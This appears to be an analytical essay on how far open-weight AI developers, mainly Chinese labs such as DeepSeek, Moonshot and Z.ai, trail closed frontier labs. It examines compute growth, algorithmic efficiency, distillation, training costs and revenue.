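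The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher range. It estimates that the compute needed to match a capability some model already has falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A follower is also trying to reach existing capabilities, but putting 60 into the formula along with a separate factor for copying would count some of the same gain twice. Models that need little compute often get part of their efficiency from distillation, and estimates usually leave out the larger model's compute, so any figure for a that includes such models already contains some of E.

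Faster progress in methods also doesn't always help the follower. In the formula, a larger a shortens the lag only if new methods reach the follower in less time than the leader's raw compute takes to grow by a factor of R/E. With R = 10, E = 3 and fivefold annual growth, that time is nine months. If new methods take longer than that to spread, faster progress lengthens the lag, because the leader gets further ahead before the follower learns of them.

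### What makes the lag grow

Suppose open-weight developers triple their compute every year while closed developers increase theirs fivefold. The compute ratio then rises by two thirds a year, and the lag lengthens each year by

ln(5/3) / ln 15 ≈ 0.19 years, or 2.3 months

Starting from R = 10 and E = 3, the compute ratio R rises to 46 in three years, and the lag grows from about 5 months to about 12. To keep the lag at about 5 months, E, the factor that copying is worth, would have to rise from 3 to 14 over the same period. If both sides' compute grew fivefold a year, the lag would stay at about 5 months.

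The 2.3 months could be too low, because improvements in methods may benefit developers with more compute the most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Ho's account of the results, this switch had the same effect as using 6.3 times the compute in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times in a run thirty times larger. A developer whose compute grows more slowly than the leader's will miss part of such gains. However, the largest experiment used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion about frontier models depends on extrapolating to 10²³.

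A private discovery increases the lag more suddenly. If a closed developer finds a method that triples its efficiency and keeps it secret, the lag in the example jumps from 5 months to 10. The lag falls back once other developers work out the method, though a single jump like this is easy to mistake for a trend.

The lag also lengthens when the frontier slows, but for a less worrying reason. If the leader's and follower's compute both grow only 2.5-fold a year, the lag for R = 10 and E = 3 is about 7 months instead of 5. The follower is no further behind in compute, but the leader took longer to make the same progress.

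The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If fifteenfold growth in effective compute is worth 14 points, and points rise with the logarithm of compute, then a 3.3-fold disadvantage is worth about 6 points. Slower growth reduces the frontier's pace to about 10 points a year, so the same 6-point gap becomes a longer lag of about seven months.

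This makes it harder to judge the effects of the pacing proposals or of a cash shortage. Suppose the leaders slow to 2.5-fold growth while open-weight developers keep tripling their compute. The compute ratio would start falling immediately, but the lag would first rise to more than 6 months and then shrink by about a month a year. Someone watching only the lag might conclude in the first few months that the slowdown was hurting open-weight developers.

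### Diminishing returns

How much a lag matters depends on how much the extra compute improves the model. In the scaling law for prediction error, or loss, an exponent of 0.155 means that a developer with a tenth of the leader's effective compute has 10^0.155 ≈ 1.43 times as much avoidable error. With the same compute ratio, the follower still has 43% more after both have improved enormously, but by then both have almost no avoidable error left. The two models end up nearly equal in loss even though the follower's lag in months hasn't shrunk.

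Gundlach and colleagues made this argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* for a far poorer follower, one that can never spend more than $1,000 on training. They assumed that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing every year and that methods improve 2.8-fold, for everyone and without delay. The leader also starts with $1,000, which places the start around 2017, but increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. The follower's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold, so that the difference in loss is

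ΔL = A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster. With their constants, the difference peaks at about 0.2 after a little more than three years. After ten years it is below 0.1, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much as the follower.

In the same example, the compute ratio rises 3.6-fold a year, so the follower falls another 5.8 months behind every year and is almost five years behind after ten years.

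Unlike the $1,000 developer, open-weight developers have growing budgets, so their disadvantage in compute increases more slowly, if at all. But they don't get every new method immediately, as that developer does. The timing is also sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, from an earlier study of scaling, the difference peaks after about ten years instead of three.

Gundlach and colleagues had little evidence from real models, and they called it inconclusive. Cheap-to-run models were catching up with the best ones on MMLU-Pro, as they had expected, but the gap was widest in 2023–2024, which didn't fit their predictions for training. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing.

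### Wider access, same leader

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from the same falling costs and emphasises who reaches a capability first. In its example, training an image classifier to recognise 93% of the pictures in a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability, which helps large investors as well as small ones. A laboratory that can train last year's best model for a fraction of the price will usually still spend its whole budget and train something better. In the paper's basic model, capabilities therefore spread to more developers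 over time, but the largest investors reach each new one first.

The access effect is large at current rates. If better methods cut the computing needed 3-fold a year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls about 4.5-fold a year. A model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $50 million in two years and $11 million in three. Many organisations could pay that, and only one of them has to publish its weights for the capability to become open. The lag is how long that takes. It is therefore hard to see how rising frontier costs could keep any particular capability closed for good, unless developers stop publishing or governments stop them.

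The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods and hardware, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relaxed each assumption. Large investors had been increasing their budgets faster than everyone else, which widens their lead. They also keep some of their methods secret, and a few design their own chips. But a large investor may also publish its model's weights, which gives everyone access to the model at once. Open-weight models therefore differ from most technologies that spread through falling costs, because a single leader's decision to publish can eliminate the lag overnight.

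Pilz and colleagues expected followers to catch up where performance has a ceiling. For example, software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer improves it much. Steeply diminishing returns would have a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues later made a similar argument. In both papers the biggest spender stays ahead, but they differ over how soon its lead stops being useful.

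### Are small differences in loss small?

In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's own record of pretraining losses, expressed as log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). This made it possible to compare losses with abilities at one of the leading companies. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

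So a difference of 0.08 in loss separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, and another 0.15 separates GPT-4 from a model that can do original mathematics. In the $1,000 example, the difference remaining after ten years is about 0.09. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI measures loss on text from its own codebase, while Gundlach and colleagues used a formula fitted to general text. Still, a difference in loss that looks negligible on a chart can evidently be obvious to every user.

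The record also fits badly with steady, diminishing returns. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a power law, the decline would slow if compute and methods improved at constant rates, so something at OpenAI must have improved much faster than before. If it was a method that open-weight developers don't have, the lag will have jumped.

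Pretraining loss doesn't explain all of the change in ability, however. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that this loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. GPT-4 came before the reasoning models, so part of the difference in ability between it and the model that did the mathematics probably comes from this later training.

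*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how much of open-weight models' progress comes from something other than lower pretraining loss. Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date. At equal loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress did not come from lower loss. Ivanov doesn't know whether this carries over to closed models. If it does, two developers could converge in loss and remain far apart in ability because one is better at the stages after pretraining. The follower could also use those stages to gain ability without matching the leader's pretraining.

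Gundlach and colleagues anticipated some of this. They noted that arithmetic problems make up a tiny share of text, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict the answers, so it can gain a new skill while its average loss barely improves. They were also unsure whether their argument holds for reinforcement learning, which can take a model beyond imitating human text.

#### Long tasks

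Small differences add up when a task has many steps. Fogelson and colleagues use a simple calculation: if a model makes a mistake on each step with probability ε, and any mistake ruins the task, then the number of steps it can complete with an even chance of success is about

n ≈ 0.69 / ε

Suppose a leader has an error rate of 0.7% per step, and a follower with a tenth of the effective compute has a rate of 1%, which is 43% higher. The leader can manage tasks of 99 steps and the follower 69. If both error rates fall to a tenth of their original values, the gap between them shrinks from 0.3 percentage points to 0.03. But the leader can then manage 990 steps and the follower 693, so the gap in task length grows from 30 steps to about 300. Real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, so the exact numbers mean little.

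For many uses, a lead like this eventually stops mattering. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion. Someone who only wants to beat human players has no reason to pay for a stronger program. The convergence claim is probably right for work of this kind, such as sorting emails, where a model only has to meet a fixed standard.

#### The value of being first

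In other kinds of work, competitors set the standard. Pilz and colleagues mention trading, where a slightly faster firm can take the whole profit, and lawsuits, where the aim is to beat the other side's argument. Fogelson and colleagues add a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. The leader would win it every year even if its advantage shrank to almost nothing. Finding an unknown software flaw before an attacker does is similar, because a model that could find it only five months later is of little use.

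Being first can also change R, which the formula treats as given. If customers pay mainly for the best model, the leader earns most of the money and can use it to buy more compute, so even a small lead can keep the compute ratio growing. If most customers are satisfied with a model that is a few months old, the leader has a harder time recovering its extra spending. Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect the difference in compute itself to shrink if revenue stops growing fast enough to justify the leaders' investment.

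## Whether better methods and copying can make up for less compute

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could match them if it got ten times as much out of each operation. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI considered whether better methods and copying could make up for a gap that large. He judges efficiency gains by whether they help developers with little compute more than those with a lot, since a gain that everyone shares leaves the compute ratio unchanged.

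A developer that trails the leaders can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could put it ahead, because it has nothing left to copy once it has caught up.

### Inventing better methods

Having few chips can push researchers towards ideas that save compute. DeepSeek developed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts. Moonshot's president said the company didn't have "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and so concentrated on basic research and efficiency, Fortune (2026) reported. Leading labs may be more cautious, since a failed idea costs far more in a run many times larger.

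Ho still expects the leaders to invent more. Researchers often need compute to test whether an idea works at scale. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. This record gives no reason to expect followers to be the better inventors, though Ho acknowledges that it doesn't prove the inventors needed a lot of compute.

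Some inventions also widen the gap even after everyone has adopted them, because they help more in larger runs. In small experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, the gain from switching to the transformer was about 2.6 times as large with ten times the compute. If another such method behaved the same way at the frontier, a tenfold lead in compute would become about a 26-fold lead in effective compute. This is far from certain, because the experiments were about a billion times smaller than today's training runs.

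Open-weight developers benefit from sharing their work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines DeepSeek's latent attention with a method that builds on academic research from late 2024, and Lambert notes in Interconnects that Alibaba and Nvidia have adopted related designs. Each team can skip some experiments that another has already published. But OpenAI and Anthropic can read the same papers, so sharing lowers open-weight developers' costs without giving them methods the leaders lack. Their combined budget is also small. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai did together.

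### Reproducing the leaders' methods

Knowing that something is possible makes it much easier to justify trying. One of Ho's examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. By rough estimates, the team used half as much compute. Its predictions averaged about 80% on a standard measure of how well a predicted shape fits the real one, against AlphaFold 2's 90%. Training AlphaFold 2 also took less than a thousandth of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, so a university could afford to experiment at nearly full scale, which followers can't do with frontier language models.

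The months after OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, are a closer parallel. Several other developers soon had their own reasoning models, some using several times less compute. However, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the others were further behind than the time between announcements. Ho has also heard that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. If that's true, a company with plenty of compute copied the method at least as fast as companies with less, so copying did little to narrow the gap between them.

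Developers who copy the leaders should at least avoid paying for the leaders' dead ends. Lambert thinks this explains a good part of Chinese developers' efficiency, because American companies spend heavily on big new steps and catching up is cheaper. The accounts that Denain and Wu examined only weakly support this, since Z.ai evidently still had to run a great many experiments.

Economists have tried to measure how much companies gain from one another's research. According to one estimate that Ho cites, a company's market value rises by 2–3% when others working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%. Market value isn't compute efficiency, but it is hard to see how an effect of that size could replace nine tenths of a budget. The leaders can copy too, most easily from developers who publish their models. Researchers also move in both directions, and many go from universities with little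 compute to the companies with the most.

### Distillation

Distilling a competitor's stronger model does better on Ho's test because only a follower can do it. Strictly, distillation means training a small model to reproduce the probabilities a larger one assigns to every possible next token. Followers usually can't see those probabilities in a closed model, so they train on the text it produces.

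For example, DeepSeek used R1 to teach several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to reason. The table gives their scores on competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). R1 uses only some of its parameters for each token, and its parameter count in the table includes only those.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
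| Qwen 32B, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model came within about three points of the 32-billion-parameter model on every test. Below 14 billion parameters, scores fell quickly, except on MATH. The smallest model answered 34% of the GPQA questions correctly, where guessing among the four options would get 25%. Ho would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

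DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. By the six-times formula, one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute behind R1. That figure covers only adding reasoning to a model that was already capable. It excludes the compute Alibaba used to pretrain the Qwen models on trillions of tokens and the compute DeepSeek used to train the teacher.

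Ho compared the compute used for the distilled models with the pretraining compute a model would normally need for the same scores. Distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the saving varies so much between tests, neither figure is a good guide to how much compute distillation saves overall.

Two other cases cover a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which means about a sixth of the compute for models of equal size. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so it can account for at most a six-fold saving in compute.

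The other case is OpenAI's "mini" models. Based on their speed, Ho thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time in direct comparisons. The difference is clearer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Epoch AI gives GPT-5 mini a score of 145.6 and GPT-5 a score of 150.0. That gap equals nearly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The mini models are often weakest at recalling facts.

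Ho guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but probably doesn't close it. If that factor is three, the remaining lag is about five months at recent growth rates.

Getting enough text to distil from doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange were 10,000 tokens long, as Lambert assumes, they would contain 130 billion tokens, over thirty times what DeepSeek used on the Qwen models. Other signs of copying are harder to interpret. For example, Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written web pages.

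Distillation also can't replace all of a follower's training. To work reliably on long tasks, a model generally has to learn from its own attempts, so the follower still needs practice environments and compute for reinforcement learning. A distilled model may also do better on popular benchmarks than in ordinary use, in which case its scores will overstate how much compute its developer has saved.

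Some distillation doesn't copy competitors' models. Moonshot trained nine specialised teacher models in-house and distilled them into Kimi K3, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026) describes how DeepSeek merged ten teachers into V4. A leader can do the same with its own models, so this doesn't reduce the compute ratio.

### Keeping the best models in-house

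The leaders can make distillation harder by keeping their strongest models to themselves or selling them only to chosen customers. This costs them revenue, and it wouldn't necessarily lengthen the measured lag, which is counted from a closed model's release. Holding a model back for three months delays both its release and the follower's distillation by three months. But it does widen the gap between what the follower can offer and what the leader has in-house.

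An unreleased model can also help its owner do research. The leaders have better models and more chips to run them on, so Ho thinks the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026 he considered the effect perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change in the next few years. Suppose in-house models raised the leaders' rate of improvement in methods from threefold to fourfold a year, while followers stayed at threefold because the leaders kept their discoveries secret. If both sides' compute grew fivefold a year, the followers' lag would lengthen by a little over a month each year.

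Followers can use their own models in the same way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that, late in the model's development, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. K3 also cut the running time of one of DeepSeek's attention kernels by 55%. The leaders' advantage here therefore depends on how much better their in-house models are and how many copies they can afford to run. If each generation of models makes AI assistance much more valuable, even a lead of a few months could matter.

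### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

The best-known figure for the cost of training an open-weight model is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

The figure is believable as the price of a final training run. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The chips would have had to run at about a third of their standard peak speed to do that in 2.788 million chip-hours. That is within the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for runs of this kind, and DeepSeek also used a faster, less precise form of arithmetic.

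The $5.6 million figure excludes failed runs, tests of methods and data, salaries, chip purchases, and the later reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. If the final run made up the same share of R&D compute as at MiniMax or Z.ai, V3's R&D compute cost about $25–45 million.

Comparing unlike costs can exaggerate DeepSeek's efficiency. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, nearly 900 times the $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run. OpenAI's spending on final runs alone was about 86 times V3's, and even that covered several models.

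A similar reported cost, $4.6 million, circulated for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. entropytown (2025) traces the figure to an anonymous source quoted by CNBC. The underlying model has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). At V3's price per operation, pretraining it would have cost about $5 million, so the rumoured figure is plausible for pretraining and probably covers little else.

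### The claim that Chinese models cost a tenth as much

A broader claim, that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, spread in July 2026. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) credits it to the bank UBS. According to *Chinese AI's Cost Advantage Keeps Growing, UBS Securities Says* (Zhang, 2026), Xiong Wei, an internet analyst at UBS Securities in China, made the claim at a media briefing, citing the bank's own data. Neither article explains how UBS arrived at a tenth.

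By September, Xiong had changed the claim, saying that R&D costs at some Chinese developers may be less than 10% of those at their international peers (Zhang, *Chinese AI Models Are Winning on Efficiency, Not Subsidies, UBS Securities Says*). The earlier claim was about training costs at the leading developers. Xiong based the new one on public data, but American companies disclose few technical details, and UBS has to estimate how their models work.

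A ratio of ten is plausible. It may be too small, since OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost 23 to 35 times as much as MiniMax's or Z.ai's. But MiniMax's and Z.ai's models were less capable than OpenAI's, so their lower spending doesn't by itself show that they were more efficient. Xiong attributes part of the difference to smaller models and most of it to better algorithms and engineering. Testing this explanation requires comparing models of similar capability.

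### Similar scores from less compute

Epoch AI's data make such a comparison possible, although its compute estimates for the closed models in the table are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version (open) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
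| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on about an eleventh of the compute. This supports the UBS figure less than it appears to, because Moonshot released K2.5 more than five months later, when better methods were available to everyone. If methods improve threefold a year, the later release accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and the 1.8-point shortfall accounts for another factor of about 1.4 at the frontier's recent pace. Adjusting for both reduces K2.5's compute advantage from about elevenfold to nearly fivefold. If methods improve tenfold a year, the remaining advantage is only about twofold.

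The remaining factor of two to five is close to what Ho expects from distillation, but it also includes the effects of any better engineering at Moonshot, any tuning for benchmarks and the error in the GPT-5 estimate. The uncertainty ranges around the two ECI scores also overlap. By the time K2.5 came out, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which scores 153.7.

Comparing a single pair of models can mislead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used nearly eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and 86 times as much as Moonshot used for the open-weight K2.5, yet Grok 4 scored lower than both. Ho thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. An open-weight developer can therefore overtake a closed one that uses its compute badly, but the argument that rising training costs will widen the gap is about closed developers that use their compute well.

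Eight open-weight models in Epoch AI's data that came out between May 2025 and January 2026 have compute estimates between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so compute per model barely grew. Yet K2.5 scored six points more than the updated R1 had eight months earlier. OpenAI's top score rose by about seven points from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December. Better methods, copying and more work after pretraining therefore let open-weight developers improve nearly as fast as OpenAI for most of a year.

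### Kimi K3's larger training run

In 2026 the leading open-weight developers began to train much larger models. On 24 April DeepSeek released V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token (Willison, *DeepSeek V4*, 2026). DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3. Moonshot followed in July with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active (*Kimi K3* technical report, 2026).

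The table estimates each model's training compute with the six-times formula and prices each operation as DeepSeek did for V3. K3's compute depends on how much text Moonshot trained it on, so the table gives a range for K3, using amounts of text from what Moonshot used for K2 to what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Cost at V3's price |
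|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | $5 million |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $16 million |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 1.0–2.1 × 10²⁵ | $16–35 million |

These figures are rough and too low, because they exclude reinforcement learning, which was a substantial part of K3's training. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes during K3's training and evaluation. These are isolated computing environments where the model could practise tasks or take tests.

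Open-weight developers had made fast progress with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but mostly on base models of around a trillion parameters. Moonshot justified its larger training run by arguing that, if this continued, open-weight models would become more alike while the best closed models pulled further ahead. In *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间*, Huxiu (2026) describes K3 as a correction to the earlier strategy of distillation plus reinforcement learning, whose quick gains had hidden how little pretraining had grown.

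Moonshot reports that changes to the design, training recipe and data made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2, which had come out a year earlier. Raw pretraining compute grew three- to sevenfold over the same year, if the assumed range is right. Together, these raise effective compute 8- to 17-fold, with more than half of the increase coming from the additional raw compute. The leaders' effective compute has been growing roughly 15-fold a year, so Moonshot may just about have kept up, but it would have fallen well short with the efficiency gain alone.

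Copying from closed models may have mattered less this time. Lambert concluded from the release materials that distilling American models contributed at most a little to K3. He can't verify this without seeing Moonshot's training data, and Anthropic had earlier named Moonshot among the companies distilling Claude. But if he's right, Moonshot got close to the frontier mainly by building models the way the leaders do.

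Efficiency gains still help make up for less compute. Even at the top of the assumed range, K3 used less than a third of the pretraining compute estimated for GPT-5, and in Moonshot's own tests it beat GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than GPT-5. Days before K3's launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder. That prediction held, but only narrowly, as K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

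Z.ai has kept improving its models without using a larger base model. It built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2 but put more compute into reinforcement learning and a wider range of long tasks. In October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, 6–7 months behind the closed frontier.

Efficiency gains alone were probably never going to be enough for long. A follower whose compute stays flat has to make up for the leaders' fivefold annual growth through copying, which provides only a several-fold gain in total. Open-weight developers managed for most of a year while barely increasing the size of their training runs, but then Moonshot and DeepSeek both decided to spend more.

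Chinese developers have had fewer customers than American ones, so they could put a larger share of their chips into training, as Lambert points out. That advantage may not last, because a follower that gains customers has to choose between serving them and training its next model. Demand for K3 was so strong that Moonshot ran short of compute and had to stop accepting new subscribers.

The next models will probably be larger again. ByteDance's leaders reportedly want to reach 5–10 trillion parameters, after telling staff that the company would not distil. If Moonshot repeated the increase in pretraining compute it made between K2 and K3, its next run would cost roughly $50–240 million at V3's price per operation, excluding reinforcement learning and experiments.

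## How developers earn back the cost of a model anyone can download

A developer that sells a model only through its own service can charge well above the running cost and put the difference towards training the next one. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the same model and sell access to it. These hosts never paid for the training, so they can profit at prices just above their computing costs. The developer has to come close to their prices or lose customers, and either way it has less money for the next model.

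How much this matters depends on how much the model cost to train. Suppose a closed developer receives all customer spending on its model and keeps 60 cents of each dollar after running costs. Suppose also that an open-weight developer receives only a quarter of the spending on its model, because hosts take the rest, and keeps only 20 cents of each dollar it receives because of competition.

| Cost to recover | Customer spending needed if the model is closed | Customer spending needed if the weights are public |
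|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $17 million | $200 million |
| $1 billion | $1.7 billion | $20 billion |

The open-weight developer needs twelve times as much customer spending in both rows. But a profitable owner can write off $10 million as research or advertising. DeepSeek began more or less that way, with money from its founder's hedge fund, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Few owners could afford to lose $1 billion on a model, especially when its successor may be due within months.

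### How quickly hosts move in

The invented shares in this example are close to the real ones for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. In *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an account of a study by Epoch AI, 张 follows the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose between hosts. Z.ai listed the model there at half price on 26 August 2026 and published the weights at the same time. A day later, 12 other hosts were selling it. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. In those 20 days, Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%. Its own daily traffic dropped by 70%, although total use of the model grew by 17%.

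The problem is probably smaller outside OpenRouter, whose customers can switch hosts very easily. But the Epoch AI study also estimates that only about 8% of all spending on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek nevertheless earns a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) of 70–80% on access to its V4 models, according to the study. It can do so because the price depends on outside hosts' costs, which can be higher than the developer's. If the most efficient outside host spends $1 to process a million tokens and the developer spends 30 cents, the developer can charge 99 cents, undercut every host and keep about 70% of the price. Z.ai has little or no such advantage, and its margin on model access was about 25% in the first half of 2026.

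### A tenth of the revenue

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026, concludes that Chinese AI firms are still far behind their American peers in revenue and profitability. Rhodium estimates that seven Chinese developers together have annualised revenue of $10.7 billion from their models, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have $105 billion between them. Investors, however, pay more for each dollar of Chinese revenue:

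| Company | Annualised revenue | Valuation per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $21 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | $34 |
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion | $46 |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | $50 |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | $163 |

According to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), Rhodium also found that cloud platforms usually pay the developer no licence fee when they host a Chinese open-weight model. An American company can therefore use a Chinese model every day without the model's developer earning anything.

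Epoch AI's October study, by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho, reached nearly the same total. It found that six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The Chinese firms' income comes from consumer apps, access to models, custom work for companies and governments, licence fees, and indirect gains in cloud computing and advertising.

The two studies differ most on DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates its revenue at about $1 billion, twice Rhodium's figure. At DeepSeek's reported valuation of $74 billion, Epoch AI's estimate would lower the table's $163 of valuation per dollar of revenue to $74, still the highest of the five. Anthropic's figure is probably a little flattering. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that when customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only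 its own share.

The specialised Chinese model developers, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, together have about $4.6 billion in revenue to draw on by Epoch AI's figures, or 4% of what OpenAI and Anthropic take in. Total Chinese revenue is about a tenth of what those two companies take in, but $6.4 billion of it goes to ByteDance and Alibaba, which have other large businesses.

But the argument that the gap will widen depends on growth rates, and some open-weight developers' revenue has grown at least as fast as that of their closed rivals. Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion in August, while Anthropic's grew about sevenfold between the end of 2025 and the end of July. In little more than half a year, Anthropic went from earning about 120 times as much as Z.ai to about 40 times as much. MiniMax's revenue grew roughly fourfold between February and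 August, about as fast as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Growth from such a small base is a poor guide to the next few years, but revenue so far doesn't support the idea that open-weight developers must fall further behind in spending.

### Selling access and services

Chinese consumer apps have many users but earn little from them. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, has about 380 million monthly users. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, but only 1.8 million of them paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%. OpenAI has the same problem, with only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paying in 2025, but its cheapest Plus subscription costs $20 a month, compared with about 79 yuan (roughly $11) for Z.ai's.

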